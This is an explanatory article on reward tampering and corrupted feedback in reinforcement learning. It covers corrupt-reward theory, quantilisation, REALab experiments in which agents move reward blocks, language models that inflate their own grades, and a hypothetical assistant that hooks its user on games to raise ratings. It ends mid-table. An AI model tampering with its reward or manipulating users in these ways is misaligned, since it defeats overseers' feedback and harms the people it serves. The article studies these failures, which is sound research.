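# Is a secure reward function a realistic assumption in deployed reinforcement learning, and what happens when it fails?

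## What does reinforcement learning assume about its reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error, without being shown the right answer. The agent acts on its environment and receives a number, called the reward, that scores how well it is doing. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. The standard theory assumes that the reward arrives intact because nothing the agent does can interfere with the process that produces it. This is true by construction for a program that plays chess against itself, but for a system that works among people and machines, it is a factual claim that can be false.

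The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. At each time step the robot is in some state, which in this simple example is whether its battery charge is high or low. It then takes an action, which can be to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, if the battery is low, go home and recharge. The robot then receives a reward and enters a new state. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot. The process is called "Markov" because the chances of each next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each available action in every state.

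Learning aims at the policy with the highest expected return, where the return adds up all future rewards and shrinks the distant ones:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to a return of 10. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and a robot trained that way would never recharge, since recharging earns nothing now while waiting earns an occasional can. A larger γ can make recharging worthwhile, because a charged robot can search safely and searching finds more cans than waiting. Reinforcement learning is appealing mostly because it can give up reward now for more of it later. The same calculation would favour a detour to the reward sensor if that led to a higher return.

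### Where the textbook draws the line

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's motors, gripper and camera therefore belong to the environment, and the agent is only the part that chooses actions. They also place the reward calculation outside the agent, even if the computer that performs it is inside the robot, "because it defines the task facing the agent". If the agent could set its reward at will, the reward would no longer define a task, because the best policy would be to write in the highest number and stop.

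The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge. The theory assumes that the agent cannot change how its reward is computed, but the agent may know everything about that computation. Even with this knowledge it can still face a hard problem, much as a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and fail to solve it.

In Sutton and Barto's convention, reward is out of the agent's reach in the sense that the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. The robot still influences its reward whenever it picks up a can, but the convention rules out getting reward in a way that bypasses the cans. That is a reasonable assumption in a book about algorithms, but it does not prevent a robot in an actual office from doing so. Sutton and Barto themselves describe reward design as building the part of the environment that computes each reward and sends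 it to the agent, and that part is a physical object in the same world as the robot. Their last chapter warns that agents can find unexpected and even dangerous ways to make their environments deliver reward.

An MDP is still well defined when the agent can corrupt its reward. If covering the camera produces a high reward, we can add "camera covered" as a state with that reward, and the result is a valid MDP whose best policy is to cover the camera. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that from the agent's side this is not a bug, only a fact about how the environment works. But earning the highest return no longer means doing the intended job. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, list the connection between high return and the intended job among the implicit assumptions of the MDP framework and question it.

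### Secure and accurate

The connection can break in two places, and Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, a DeepMind paper about a simulated world where agents can disturb their own reward, keep them apart. To follow them it helps to split the process up. The reward function is the rule that scores how well behaviour meets the intended task. The reward channel is everything between an event in the world and the number the learning algorithm receives: sensors, people, logs, software, storage. True feedback is what the channel would report if undisturbed, and observed feedback is what the learner in fact gets. ("Feedback" is the wider word, since a learner can also get demonstrations or advice.)

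The secure feedback assumption is that observed feedback always equals true feedback, whatever the agent does. The accurate feedback assumption is that the true feedback describes what the designer wants.

A reward can be inaccurate even when the channel that delivers it works correctly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course but no direct credit for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to their reappearance. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The channel was intact, since the agent earned every point under the game's rules, but those points did not measure how well it raced.

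*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives an imaginary example in which only security fails. Whenever a house-cleaning robot steps under the shower, its reward sensor shorts out and reports the highest possible value. Even if the designer had written a flawless rule for scoring a clean house, the robot would get the highest reward in the shower while the house stayed dirty. OpenAI could have fixed the boat's reward by rewriting it to reward progress, but rewriting the robot's rule would not help, because the rule no longer determines the reported value when the robot is in the shower.

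The boat's behavior is reward gaming, which means scoring well on a badly specified reward that the system computes exactly as written. Both failures are usually called reward hacking, though usage is loose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from August 2026, uses that term for both a robot that triggers a sensor without doing its task and a language model that writes at length because its reward model associates length with quality. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues called both the boat and shower examples "corruption". A narrower sense is more useful here, in which corruption is any gap between true and observed feedback. The shower example fits that definition, but the boat example does not.

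### Accident, agent, outsider

The secure feedback assumption, taken literally, excludes all corruption of the reward. Some corruption is accidental, as when a sensor fails or a program has a bug. Corruption caused by the agent's own actions is called tampering, whether or not the agent intends it. Outsiders can also poison the data, for instance by hijacking the channel or submitting false ratings.

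The cause of a reward error matters because different causes affect training differently. Most reinforcement learning methods cope with random noise, which averages out. Everitt and colleagues point out in the 2017 paper that corruption is harder to handle because the observed reward can be wrong in a consistent direction. Even a consistent error may be harmless if it adds the same amount to every option, since the options keep the same ranking. An error that depends on what the agent does changes the ranking, and the agent then learns to favor whichever action has its reward overstated the most. Interference by an outsider depends on the outsider's plans instead, and ordinary security measures such as passwords and access limits address it. These measures help less against an agent that must deal with the people and machines that supply its reward.

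An accident can gradually become tampering during training. The shower robot's faulty wiring is an accident, and its first visit to the shower may be one too, since agents try random actions to learn. By the hundredth visit, the robot is going there because of the reward. Kumar and colleagues concede that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that "actively" tampers from one that merely fails to keep its feedback mechanism working. In their simulator, they measure task performance and the discrepancy between the value that entered the mechanism and the value that came out, and compare both with a baseline agent. This difficulty is a good reason to define tampering by its cause, without reference to motive.

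### Changing the rule or changing the evidence

Everitt and colleagues in 2019 divided tampering according to where it strikes, before analysing each kind with causal diagrams.

Reward function tampering changes the rule that computes the reward, usually a program on a nearby computer. In one hypothetical case, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which makes the reward function always return the maximum. Another case is partly real, because some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves in the game. A capable enough agent could use it to rewrite its score. If people train the reward function with their feedback, distorting that training is also tampering. More generally, users assume that certain conditions hold, such as the agent not editing the code, under which the program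 will come to match what they intend. An agent tampers when it makes those conditions fail.

Input tampering falsifies the information that reaches the reward function without changing the function itself. For example, a self-driving car stops driving because a bug in its GPS receiver makes it appear to be at its destination. In a small grid world from the same paper, an agent earns reward for the diamonds it observes in a goal area, and it can add fake diamonds to its own view. A robot that turns its head also changes what its camera shows, but that is not tampering. The definition therefore concerns the relation between the readings and the relevant facts, and it allows that relation to vary within the range the designer intended, which someone has to specify.

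An engineer can run a reward program on any test input and compare the output with the right answer. The relation between the world and a camera feed is much harder to test, because each test input is a state of the world.

The border between tampering and gaming isn't sharp either. Everitt and colleagues state that input tampering is a kind of gaming in which the agent fools the reward function. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess and closes its eyes. Whether this is gaming or tampering depends on what the designer took the rule to be. The robot gamed the rule if it was "no mess in view", but tampered with the evidence if the rule was "no mess in the office" and the camera supplied the evidence. A robot that is rewarded for each mess it cleans, and makes messes in order to clean them, is gaming on either reading because its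 sensors register every mess correctly.

### The personal assistant

In these examples, the reward depends on a wire that can be cut or a lens that can be covered, but often a person scores the agent. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, observe that every task specification has a physical form, whether it is a reward function stored on a computer or preferences stored in somebody's head. An agent deployed in the real world can potentially affect that physical form, while an agent in a sandboxed simulator cannot.

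The REALab paper and *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), both by DeepMind researchers, use an automated personal assistant as their running example. To make the assistant useful, its designers have it regularly ask the user how satisfied they are, and train it to raise the answer. It can do this by serving the user's wishes better or by changing those wishes. Kumar and colleagues imagine an assistant that gets its user hooked on addictive games, which makes the user's wants easier to predict and therefore easier to satisfy, so the ratings go up. Uesato and colleagues add that the user might drift into the habit of giving high ratings. Both can happen without anyone breaking into the system, and even if the user answers every question honestly.

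Kumar and colleagues define the true feedback in such a case by the user's idealised preferences "prior to any manipulation". Corruption is then the difference between those preferences and the ones the user reports, which depends on the user's state of mind and on what information has reached them. This definition works but is hard to apply, because people's tastes also change for good reasons. An assistant that introduces someone to a composer they come to love has altered what satisfies them, but few would call that tampering. Krakovna and colleagues find the same problem in an imagined traffic system, which can earn approval by giving good directions or by nudging drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach. They see no clear line between the two.

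The example also shows the limits of isolation, the natural remedy for the shower robot. Designers can lock a reward computer in a room, but they cannot isolate the assistant from its user, because its job is to deal with the user. Feedback is influenceable when the agent's actions can affect its source or transmission. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues expected such feedback to become the norm for important uses of reinforcement learning, especially where people supply the feedback.

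### One word, two jobs

If an assistant's user is hooked on games and rates it excellent every time, we can only say the assistant did badly by a standard other than the ratings. Kumar and colleagues point out that the reward in an MDP is used both to evaluate a policy, by defining what counts as doing the task well, and to train it, by determining which way the learning algorithm adjusts it.

Evaluation only requires that the true reward be defined. The agent never has to see it, and it may be impossible to compute outside a simulation. For example, we can meaningfully say that the assistant failed to do what its user would have wanted without its influence, even though nobody can observe what the user would have wanted. A training algorithm, however, needs an actual number at a particular time, so something in the world has to produce, carry and store that number, and the agent's actions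 may affect any of those things. Only the training reward has to pass through such a channel, so only it can be corrupted in this sense.

Separating the training signal from the designer's objective is useful even when nobody is worried about tampering. Sutton and Barto report work in which an agent with limited computing power or information came closer to its designer's goal when it trained on a different reward. They give food as a natural example. Animals cannot observe their own evolutionary fitness, or the nutritional value of most of what they eat, so they evolved to like certain tastes. On this view, the designer may adjust the training signal and still judge the result by the original objective. A designer worried about corruption can therefore train the agent on demonstrations, or on a supervisor's opinion of a proposed action.

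In practice, developers also have to measure an agent's true performance, and the agent may influence that measurement. A company evaluating its assistant will probably survey users, whom the assistant has already influenced. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to log real task metrics separately from the training reward, which is sound advice as long as the agent's actions don't affect the measurement of those metrics too. Simulations avoid this problem. In REALab, the experimenters compute the true score from the underlying state of the simulated world, and the agent never receives it.

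## What happens to ordinary learning when the agent can alter its reward?

An ordinary learning algorithm treats whatever number it receives as the reward, so if the number is wrong, it optimises the wrong number. Random errors mostly average out, but they weaken the training signal. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) considers a case where tests score a group of a model's responses, and training reinforces each response according to its score relative to the rest of the group. Suppose a random fault swaps passes and failures for the whole group with probability p. The average training signal then shrinks to (1 − 2p) times its proper value, so a fault rate of 20% leaves 60% of the signal. As long as p is below one half, training still moves in the right direction on average. The paper notes that this holds for that kind of fault, not for faulty verifiers in general.

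Errors that the agent's own actions cause don't average out in this way, and more data only makes the agent surer of them.

### A model with a corruption function

In their 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues extended the MDP to cover these errors. Their corrupt reward MDP has the usual states, actions, transition probabilities and true reward function, with all rewards between 0 and 1. It adds a corruption function C, which turns the true reward in each state into the one the agent observes:

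observed reward in s = C(s, true reward in s)

For the shower robot, C returns 1 in the shower whatever the true reward is, and returns the true reward unchanged in the kitchen. The agent sees its state and the reading, but never the true reward. It can't change C, so it alters its reward by going to states where C is wrong.

Everitt and colleagues measure success by regret, or how much less true reward the agent collects than a policy chosen with full knowledge of the environment. The agent starts with only the information that its environment belongs to some class of possible environments. Its worst-case regret is the highest regret it would have in any environment in that class.

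Their first result is a "no free lunch" theorem, a name that mathematicians use for proofs that no method works well without assumptions. Suppose the class contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. Then every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy there is:

worst-case regret of any policy ≥ ½ × the largest worst-case regret of any policy

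The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function undoes the reversal. The agent therefore gets the same reward readings in both environments and behaves the same way, so whenever it earns a true reward of r in one, it earns 1 − r in the other.

Suppose a run lasts 100 steps, and in the original environment the best policy would earn 90 and the worst 10. In the mirror image, the best policy also earns 90 and the worst 10, but the ranking of policies is reversed. An agent that earns 90 in the original has no regret there, but in the mirror image it earns 10 and has a regret of 80. An agent that earns 50 has a regret of 40 in each. No agent can have a regret below 40 in both, and 40 is half of the largest possible regret.

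The robot's shower reward may be corrupt, in which case the robot should do something else, such as bake cakes. But the cake reward may be the corrupt one and the shower reward correct. The observed rewards are consistent with both possibilities. Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because a class that allows every corruption function leaves no connection between the observed reward and the true one. Given the theorem, anyone who proposes a remedy must state what connection they are assuming.

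The same argument also works for much milder corruption. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), an adversary replaces only a small fraction of the rewards. The proof constructs two environments with different true rewards and chooses the replacements so that the observed rewards have the same distribution in both. A learner can't tell the two environments apart however long it trains, so some error always remains.

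### Limits on corruption do not rescue the ordinary learner

Everitt and colleagues then assume that corruption is rare. They suppose that the designers may have secured some set of safe states, such as a laboratory, where the reading is always right, and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They considered limiting the size of the errors instead, but all their examples violate such a limit. The shower, for instance, gives the highest possible reading for a true reward of about zero.

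The negative result also assumes an easy environment. The agent can get from any state to any other, so it can't get trapped, and it can stay in any state it chooses. Good states are plentiful too, since at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on. Real tasks seldom let an agent stay in one good state forever. These assumptions are meant to strengthen the result, because if a learner fails under them, a hard environment can't be the reason.

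One idealised learner maximises the observed reward, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. Another allows for corrupt rewards by treating each observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, and maximises its estimate of the true reward. In some environments that meet every condition above, both learners do about as badly as possible. With n risky states, each loses 1 − 1/n per step in the long run, out of a possible 1.

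Suppose there are 100 risky states whose reward readings run from 0.01 to 1. After exploring them all, the agent settles in the state that reads 1. In a second environment the readings are the same, but two of them are wrong. The state that reads 1 is really worth 0.01, and the state that reads 0.01 is really worth 1. The agent has the same evidence, so it settles in the same state and gets 0.99 less reward per step than it could.

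This traps the learner that maximizes observed reward, and it also traps the corruption-aware learner, because nothing that learner can observe separates the two environments. The corruption-aware learner prefers whichever reading its prior beliefs associate with high true reward, and that reading may come from a corrupt state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent also learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so no independent reading can contradict an inflated one. Kumar and colleagues describe the same difficulty for Bayesian methods generally. Without data on true reward, the designer has to choose in advance how observed feedback relates to it.

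This worst-case result shows that rarity alone guarantees nothing, but not that the best state in a typical environment has the worst reading. A designer who knows that water damages sensors can rule out most of the bad environments. But the worst case is less far-fetched than it sounds, because an agent that maximises observed reward seeks out the highest reading. If even one state in a million has a badly inflated reading, the agent will tend to end up there.

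### Choosing at random among the good states

If maximising leads the agent to the corrupt state, one remedy is to maximise less. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such method, quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random from the options that score well enough instead of taking the top one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. An apple taken at random will almost certainly be good, while hard selection by a faulty standard might turn up only bad ones.

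In Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent wanders until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those whose reading is above a threshold h, goes there and stays. Let there be N states, of which at most q are corrupt. Because good states are plentiful, at least (1 − h)N states pass the threshold. At most q of those are corrupt, so the agent lands in an honest one with probability at least 1 − q/((1 − h)N), and there it earns at least h per step. A higher threshold means a better reward if all goes well but a smaller pool to draw from, in which the corrupt states make up a larger share. The best compromise is h = 1 − √(q/N), which gives

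average regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

With 2,000 states, two of them corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97. At least 63 states pass it, so the chance of drawing a corrupt one is at most about 3%. The regret is then at most about 0.06 per step, compared with nearly 1 for a maximiser in the worst case.

Everitt and colleagues tried this on a small grid. One corrupt tile gave a reading of 1 and was really worth 0, while one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9 and the empty tiles 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps, with these average rewards per step:

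| Goal tiles | Q-learning, observed | Q-learning, true | Quantiliser, observed | Quantiliser, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates how good each action is in each state and updates the estimate after each new result. It spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantiliser, here with a threshold of 0.8, had about the same observed reward, so nobody could have distinguished the two agents by observed reward alone. Its true reward was far higher when there were several goal tiles, though it varied a lot between runs, as expected when a single random draw decides where the agent stays. With one goal tile, a uniform random draw should have averaged a true reward of 0.45, but the quantiliser averaged only 0.05, or 0.38 with a lower threshold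 of 0.2. It therefore did worse than the theory predicted when good states were scarce.

The random actions that ordinary algorithms take to explore are not enough to keep them out of corrupt states. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to an honest state and many others lead to a corrupt one, so a random action usually leads to the corrupt state. The quantiliser chooses randomly among states instead of actions, so it picks the honest state half the time, however many actions lead to the corrupt one.

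Quantilisation has not become a standard defence, for good reasons. Everitt and colleagues say the version for realistic environments, where an agent can't simply stay put, is unsuitable for practical use because it must first evaluate every fixed policy. The guarantee also requires good options to outnumber corrupt ones, which a designer may be unable to check. *Embedded Agency* raises the related question of where people would get a trustworthy distribution to draw from.

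One answer is quantilization, which draws from human demonstrations. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, places it between imitating demonstrations and optimising a score. It has the better guarantee when the demonstrations are decent and the score overestimates performance, as it does when tampering raises the score. When the score underestimates performance, plain imitation or plain optimisation does better. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers methods that optimise less hard, citing Taylor, but judges them unlikely to be worthwhile because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, not only where it would do harm.

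### Queries and feedback

The 2017 model has a reward in every state and nothing else to learn from. The corrupt feedback MDP, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, also covers agents that learn from demonstrations or advice. At each step the agent takes an action and submits a query, which states what it wants feedback on. Whoever or whatever supplies the feedback answers with the true feedback, and a corruption function c then acts on the answer before the agent receives it:

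true feedback: D = δ(s, k)

observed feedback: D̃ = c(s′, k, D)

Here s is the state when the agent asks, k is the query, and s′ is the state after the agent has acted. The agent's action affects s′, which affects what happens to the answer on its way back. For the personal assistant, s′ includes the user's state of mind.

The true reward and the corruption function are part of the environment, and the true reward is used only to judge the agent. The agent designer chooses the feedback function δ. For ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer has the agent query the action it has just taken and receive that action's reward. Another designer could provide a demonstration instead, or let the agent query an action it hasn't taken.

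The no-free-lunch theorem applies here too, so Uesato and colleagues prove their results only for a restricted kind of corruption. They assume that each state adds a fixed amount to the feedback regardless of the query, like a button that raises every score. They acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real settings, since some actions might inflate only the feedback about themselves. But it makes the test easier for ordinary learning, because the corruption never reverses or erases the supervisor's answer.

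### One against ten

Ordinary learning still fails, as a simple example from Uesato and colleagues shows. An agent can either work or tamper. It learns from approval feedback, which is a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is overall, including its later consequences. The supervisor gives working 1 and tampering 0. Tampering leads to a state that adds 10 to the reading, while working leads to a state that adds nothing.

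| Action | True feedback | Added by the next state | Observed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tampering | 0 | 10 | 10 |

An ordinary learner gets feedback on the action it has just taken. It receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper, even though the supervisor correctly disapproves of tampering every time. Uesato and colleagues ran ordinary Q-learning on this problem 100 times from random starting estimates, and the learner favoured working on at most 80% of the steps in every run. The learner in this example maximises only immediate feedback, so a short horizon does not prevent tampering when tampering raises that feedback immediately.

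Tampering doesn't have to be reliable either. If it reaches the corrupted state with probability P, it yields 10P on average, which exceeds 1 whenever P is above one in ten. Uesato and colleagues' general proof works the same way. Any action that is more likely than the best action to lead to some corrupted state will look better than the best action if the corruption there is large enough.

Whether an ordinary learner fails therefore depends on the size and placement of the corruption. Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and four actions each, and made the corruptions larger in scale than the rewards. In 35% of these environments, an ordinary learner trained on approval still reached 80% of the true return of its supervisor agent, presumably because the corruption did not change which actions looked best.

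Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, announcing their two papers on the forum LessWrong, argue that blaming such examples on a badly specified reward usually frames the problem wrongly. The common argument for blaming the specification is that the agent did maximise the reward it was given. But in the example the designer specified rewards of 1 and 0, not 10. Better approval scores would not solve the problem unless the gap between them exceeded whatever the agent could add by tampering.

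*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves that even an agent that plans ahead will prefer tampering if it is always available. ("Wireheading" is an older word for taking over one's own reward signal, after rats that compulsively stimulated their brains through electrodes.) If rewards run from 0 to 1, tampering always yields 1, and honest work yields at most r < 1 on average, then tampering beats any honest action by at least 1 − r, because an agent that tampers now can keep tampering and so loses nothing later. This bound does not depend on the discount rate, so making the agent more or less patient does not remove its preference for tampering.

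Africa and Ting then trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and grade their own work. When the grade was the reward, Llama's reward for one-sentence news summaries rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed around 0.05. When an outside score was the reward, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Models whose grades had no effect on training still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, so reward doesn't explain the whole gap. Grade inflation was much smaller when the models classified film reviews, where the right answer is clear, and Mistral kept 75% accuracy in arithmetic while it inflated its grades. An agent can therefore tamper with its reward and still do its task when doing one doesn't prevent the other. The setup is an extreme case because the model only has to write down a high number, so the experiment provides little evidence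 about tampering that takes skill to find.

### A reward made of blocks

In REALab, a 3D simulation that DeepMind researchers built for internal use, tampering takes some physical effort. The agent controls an avatar, sees through its eyes, and has the task of collecting apples. The simulator doesn't give the agent its reward directly. It uses a register made of two blocks, a base block and an offset block, which sit in the same world as the apples and store a number as the distance between them along one axis. To record a reward, the system places the offset block at the distance from the base block's original position that represents the reward. The agent's learning algorithm then reads the current distance between the two blocks as the reward.

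The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. If it moves the offset block, the next reading is wrong, but the system puts the block back when it writes the next value. If it moves the base block, every later reading is wrong. The first case is roughly like a user giving one mistaken rating, and the second is roughly like a user whose standards have permanently shifted. Both kinds of corruption result from the simulation's ordinary physics, so nobody had to write a separate corruption function.

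Uesato and colleagues' main test was a task called Unlock Door. A large room contains small apples worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the avatar stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first.

They compared two agents built on R2D2, a deep Q-learning system. The standard agent learned from the reward as the blocks reported it. The other received the true reward directly from the simulator, so the blocks had no effect on its training. After training, the researchers froze each agent and measured it over 5,000 episodes. They counted an episode as tampering if the values written to and read from the register ever differed by more than 10.

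| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| True reward given directly | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks and carried them about, ignoring the apples. Its return of 1.0 is equivalent to one small apple per episode. It must also have done poorly in the 22% of episodes without recorded tampering, because matching the other agent's performance in those alone would have raised its average return above 3. Results were similar in a second task, where the agents had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. The standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes and had a return of 1.6, while the other agent tampered in 1% and had a return of 14.1.

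Most of these figures average only two random seeds. Between seeds, tampering rates varied by less than 3% and returns by less than 1, but the standard agent's tampering rate varied by 20% across three seeds. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, caused by the size of the rewards the agent found by moving the blocks, roughly 300 times the normal scale. The 78% is therefore a rough number, but a 20% variation is small next to a gap of 72 points.

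The 6% is the baseline because it shows how often blocks get moved when moving them brings no benefit. The agent that received the true reward had no reason to touch the blocks, but it sometimes knocked into them because they are solid objects in a room it has to cross. A learning method that reduces tampering to 6% has therefore removed about as much tampering as can be expected. The rate means little without the return, because an agent that stood still would never tamper but would also collect no apples.

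### What easy tampering can show

The proofs establish which behavior is best according to the readings, but not whether a neural network trained by trial and error would find it. In REALab's simulated rooms, the network did find it. Researchers can also use the simulation to compare remedies under the same conditions, as Uesato and colleagues did with a tampering detector and with agents trained on approval.

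The experiment can't show how often deployed systems tamper, because the 78% depends on where the researchers put the blocks. Kumar and colleagues report that when the blocks were too far from the apples, agents didn't explore enough to discover that moving them increased their reward, so the team adjusted the distance. The theorems avoid this issue by assuming that the agent visits every state, whereas a real agent tampers only if it happens to discover tampering during training.

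Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete unit test", after the small checks programmers run on single parts of a system. They would be very wary of using a method that fails in REALab anywhere that tampering is possible. A method that passes may still fail elsewhere, because REALab's blocks allow only a few kinds of tampering. The agent can shift all its feedback by some amount, but it can't raise the feedback for only one favoured action, whereas an agent with a human supervisor might do that through flattery.

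In another respect, tampering is harder in REALab than it might be outside. An agent can collect every apple without learning that the blocks move, so it learns nothing about tampering from the task. A personal assistant has to learn how its user reacts in order to be useful, and that knowledge would also help it influence the user's ratings. Reaching the blocks in REALab also takes a long series of small movements, most of which earn no reward. An agent that issues instructions to other software may set off an equally long series with a single action, which it could discover by accident while trying to do its job.

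## Is the reward out of reach when sensors measure the result?

The reward is often out of reach. In the REALab paper, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that many deployments of reinforcement learning in 2020 were effectively secure because engineers had kept the agent's actions separate from the reward mechanism. In a simulated board game, the agent's moves cannot change the code that keeps score. In robotics, the computers that calculate the reward and run the learning algorithm are often outside the area where the robot works.

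Whether a particular system is this safe depends on several conditions. One is how much a single action can do, since an agent might disturb its reward in one step if each action starts a whole routine. Another is how much the task requires the agent to handle the things that produce its feedback, since it may be hard to do the task without disturbing them. It also matters how well the designers have isolated the feedback channel, whether the agent learns from feedback gathered while it acts, and how long a disturbance lasts. Kumar and colleagues point out that designers can more easily rule out large, permanent changes in advance, but those changes are also worth the most to an agent that finds one.

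Here is how three systems compare:

| | Board game in a simulator | Cooling plant | Robot arm judged by camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | A legal move | A new pump speed or temperature setting | A small movement of the arm |
| Overlap of task and feedback | None | The air and water that the agent moves also flow past the thermometers | The arm works in front of the camera |
| What designers can isolate | Everything | Meters and logs, but not the air around the probes | The reward computer, but not the scene |
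| Feedback gathered while acting | Yes, at little risk | Only if the agent learns on the live plant | Usually |
| How long a disturbance lasts | None occurs without a bug | As long as the airflow does | One attempt if the arm blocks the view, all later ones if it knocks the camera |

The board game meets the assumption about as well as anything can, and the cooling plant comes close. But suppose an agent earns reward for saving energy as long as the thermometer in a server room reads below 25°C. If the thermometer hangs near a vent, the agent can keep the reading low without tampering with the thermometer or making it inaccurate. It can blow a little cold air over the thermometer and let the far end of the room heat up.

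More thermometers would help, and other measurements in the plant can also help check a reading. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes a measurement fault, which changes only one reading, from a change in the process, which can spread to other variables. A real rise in temperature should therefore show up elsewhere in the plant, while a broken thermometer's error affects only its own reading until a controller acts on it and changes the plant too.

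The robot arm is the hardest of the three to secure. Walls and passwords protect the reward program, but the camera has to point at the arm's workspace, so the arm can affect what the camera records. A person who judges the arm through the same camera has the same problem.

### From the workbench to the stored number

*PAKT* (2026), a method for teaching robots assembly tasks such as inserting pegs and computer memory, has a typical reward channel. A camera on the robot's wrist photographs the work. A pretrained neural network extracts features from the image, and a classifier turns them into a success score between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 if the score is above 0.85 and 0 otherwise.

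First, success may not be visible. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) note that *Robometer*, their reward model for scoring videos of robots, has no direct access to contact forces or grasp stability. A memory module that looks seated but makes poor contact could earn full reward.

A camera may capture only part of the scene. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) reviewed recordings of robots trained on video-based rewards and found three recurring sources of error: incomplete views, missed brief events, and partial credit based on appearance, given when an object was near its goal or lined up with it but not in place. Signal processing can also cause brief events to be missed. Robometer processes eight frames at a time, so a short slip between two frames can go undetected.

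Raising the threshold lets fewer failures pass but rejects more successes. Finally, the system stores the number, and its other parts use it as if it were correct. In Liang and colleagues' robot experiments, a success score above 0.6 also ended the attempt, so a false success stopped the robot before it could finish the task.

### Five false successes in a thousand

A sensor can classify almost every state correctly and still ruin the training. Suppose a robot's attempts can end in 1,000 different states, of which 10 are real successes. The sensor passes all 10, but it also passes 5 of the other 990 by mistake. It is right about 99.5% of the states, yet a third of the 15 states it passes are failures.

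The robot doesn't reach every state equally often, either. Say that before training it ends in a real success 1% of the time and in a false one 2% of the time, because setting a part down beside a slot is easier than getting it in. What training does to these figures depends on the method. One common method rewards high scores but penalises the policy for moving away from where it started. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use the known formula for the best policy under that rule:

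new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. All 15 passing states have the same score, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the false ones stay twice as common as the real ones. When 99% of attempts earn the reward, 66% of attempts are false successes and 33% are real. The classifier hasn't changed, but its error rate on this robot's attempts has risen from 2% to 66%. Without the penalty, a learner may do even worse and settle entirely on whichever passing state it found first.

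A reward classifier's test results are a poor guide to how it will do in training. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) warns that a classifier with 95% precision offline (meaning that 95% of the attempts it passes are real successes) can still make many errors once the robot is learning. Precision depends on the mix of attempts, and training changes that mix. To deal with this, the researchers kept correcting labels and retraining the classifier as the robot learned.

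But a false success does no harm if the robot can't reach it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checking, supports this with evidence from language models. One false positive, triggered by the word "python", cut a model's first-try accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Another, which occurred only half the time, had no such effect because it gave too little advantage over honest answers.

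### Robots trained on what a camera shows

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with the reward coming either from a person or from a model that took video as input. They tested each policy 20 times.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
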